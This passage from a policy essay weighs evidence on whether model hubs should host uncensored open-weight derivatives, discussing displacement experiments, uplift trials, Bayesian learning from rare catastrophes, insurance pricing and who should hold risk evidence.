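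To measure displacement, Hugging Face could run an experiment that outsiders can't. It could choose 200 popular uncensored derivatives, put a random half behind an identity check, and track downloads of both halves on every site that publishes them. Suppose monthly downloads of the restricted half fall from 10,000 to 1,000 on Hugging Face and rise from 2,000 to 6,000 elsewhere, while nothing changes for the other half. Total downloads of the restricted half have then fallen by 42%, from 12,000 to 7,000, and downloads from other sites have replaced 4,000 of the 9,000 that Hugging Face lost.

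The 42% figure covers all users, and criminals may be more persistent than most. To estimate *m*, the share of harm that a refusal prevents, researchers would also have to track where criminals get their models, for instance by watching the forums where they trade tools. Hugging Face's October removal of a GLM-5.3 derivative can't stand in for such an experiment, because the same uploader's similar models stayed up and anyone who wanted the removed one could have switched to those without leaving the site. According to 何, one of them, a GLM-5.3 version, supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

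Even an attack that used an uncensored derivative might not involve a download. The notes to Lambert and Brand's podcast link to two companies that offer online access to models with their refusals removed. An attack through one of them would be a reason to regulate the service as well as to question the hub.

### Why the same result can leave both sides unmoved

Suppose a trial finds that 5% of beginners complete a dangerous task with only the internet, 15% with the best older open-weight model, and 16% with a new one. A defender of neutral hosting who compares the two models sees a gain of one percentage point, while a gatekeeper who compares the new model with the internet sees success more than triple. Both have read the trial correctly, so a larger trial wouldn't resolve their disagreement unless they first agreed on a baseline.

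People also disagree about whether researchers must show that a model is dangerous before a hub refuses it, or show that it is safe before a hub hosts it. In the Cambridge trial, the range for how much AI multiplied beginners' chance of success ran from 0.74 to 2.62. People who want proof of danger will point out that this range includes the possibility that AI had no effect, while people who want proof of safety will point out that it includes more than a doubling.

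The defender and the gatekeeper could make the next trial more useful by agreeing beforehand on a threshold for refusing to host a model. Suppose they agreed that a model is too dangerous to host if it multiplies a beginner's chance of success by more than 1.5. The defender would then support refusal if the trial's whole range were above 1.5, and the gatekeeper would support hosting if the whole range were below it. The Cambridge range would change neither position, but a range of 1.7 to 2.3 would commit the defender to supporting refusal.

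Some positions don't depend on trial results. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed the reasons people support open models. One was scientific progress, and evidence could affect how much weight that deserves. Another was freedom, which he summed up by asking why anyone should get to control the world's most powerful technologies. He traced this to the free software movement of the 1980s, which holds that people should be able to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition of 1998 similarly rules out discrimination against people or fields of use. Someone who holds these principles strictly would object to an identity check even if a trial had shown a large uplift.

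In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) define open source as a process for sharing and building technology publicly, and call that process safe and secure. A claim about a process is hard to test against a particular model, because openness could be good for software in general and still be a mistake for one model that helps people grow viruses.

Gatekeepers can have fixed commitments too. Someone who objects to supplying a weapon even if others will supply it won't change their mind because a study finds that nearly all users turned away by one host get the model from another.

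Distrust of the people who produce the evidence has a similar effect. One reader of Greenblatt's post, from another technical field, dismissed much AI safety research as self-serving because leading AI companies and employees with large shareholdings stood to gain from its conclusions. Gatekeepers could say the same about Nvidia. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, warned a conference in Barcelona that frontier abilities are now available to anyone "with no guardrails". A result will persuade more people if somebody with the opposite interest has been able to check it.

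### What a few quiet months are worth

Waiting to see what happens works badly for rare events. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is an 80% chance that a newly released model is dangerous, and a defender of neutral hosting thinks the chance is 20%. They agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year if the model is dangerous and 1% a year, from other causes, if it isn't.

Six months then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was about 95% if the model is dangerous and 99.5% if it isn't. Because a quiet six months was likely either way, the gatekeeper's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 80% to 79%, and the defender's from 20% to 19%. It would take about another fourteen and a half quiet years to bring the gatekeeper's estimate down to 50%.

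If a catastrophe had happened in those six months, the defender's estimate would have risen from 20% to 72%, and the gatekeeper's from 80% to 98%. Both would learn far more from one catastrophe than from years without one, but too late to prevent it or recall the model.

Greenblatt's figure for a severe pandemic was far lower, at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, a gatekeeper who started with 80% confidence would need nearly 1,400 years without such a pandemic to fall to 50%. That is too slow for a hub to learn from experience, so it has to rely on trials and on tests of the defences.

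People can also estimate the harm from a disaster before it happens. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. For hubs, the exercise would be most useful if each insurer gave two prices, one assuming a given model is downloadable and one assuming it isn't. The difference would be an estimate of *H*, the yearly harm from making the model freely available. Insurers have no record of such attacks, so the prices would partly be guesses. But insurers would have to state how many attackers they expect and how likely each one is to succeed, so people could see which assumptions they disagreed about.

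### Who should hold the evidence?

The relevant evidence is currently scattered. Companies that sell closed models can see some of the attempts to misuse their models. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Pearl (2026), *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. Scientists and defence experts later checked how accurate and helpful the answers were.

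Such records bear on the number of would-be attackers, the most uncertain figure in Greenblatt's estimate. Most people who ask such questions probably never intend to act, so a count of requests sets only a loose limit. It also misses anyone who downloads a model and asks in private. Still, OpenAI knows more about this than any hub does, and it could share totals with an independent researcher without naming users.

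Hubs have download records, while security companies and police can examine attackers' machines. Hubs rarely test models for dangerous abilities, so they depend on developers to do it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. It argues that governments should be able to harmonise, verify and enforce developers' "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a particular step if a model reaches a particular ability. A hub could make such a commitment too, but someone else would have to tell it when a model met the condition.

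Outsiders can test what open-weight models are capable of more easily than they can test closed ones. CTC West Point points out that uplift becomes observable only when a model's safeguards have failed, so an outside tester of a closed model must get past its safeguards or ask the company for a version without them. Anyone with the skill and hardware can remove an open-weight model's refusals and repeat a test, so a developer, a rival and a government can all check the same claim about the same files. Tech Against Terrorism has built a benchmark that compares how much help closed and open-weight models give terrorists and how readily they give it.

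Full publication is harder for biology. A government that has tested whether a model can help make a weapon has good reason to classify the details, since the questions and the best answers could help an attacker. But a hub only needs to know which files the government tested, whether the testers removed the refusals, which threshold they applied, and how confident they are in the result. The government could publish all of that without publishing any of the questions.

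A hub would then be refusing a lawful model because of evidence that neither it nor the developer could inspect. Greenblatt wants experts without a conflict of interest to scrutinise companies' tests and be free to comment publicly. Governments could adapt this for classified results by letting the developer and the hub each nominate a scientist with security clearance, who could read the full results and say publicly whether they support the refusal. For releases likely to exceed his threshold for helping amateurs, Greenblatt would give the decision to an impartial body, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly. An assembly would probably be too slow to judge each new model, but it could decide in advance how much risk to tolerate and who has to prove what, since no laboratory trial can settle those questions.
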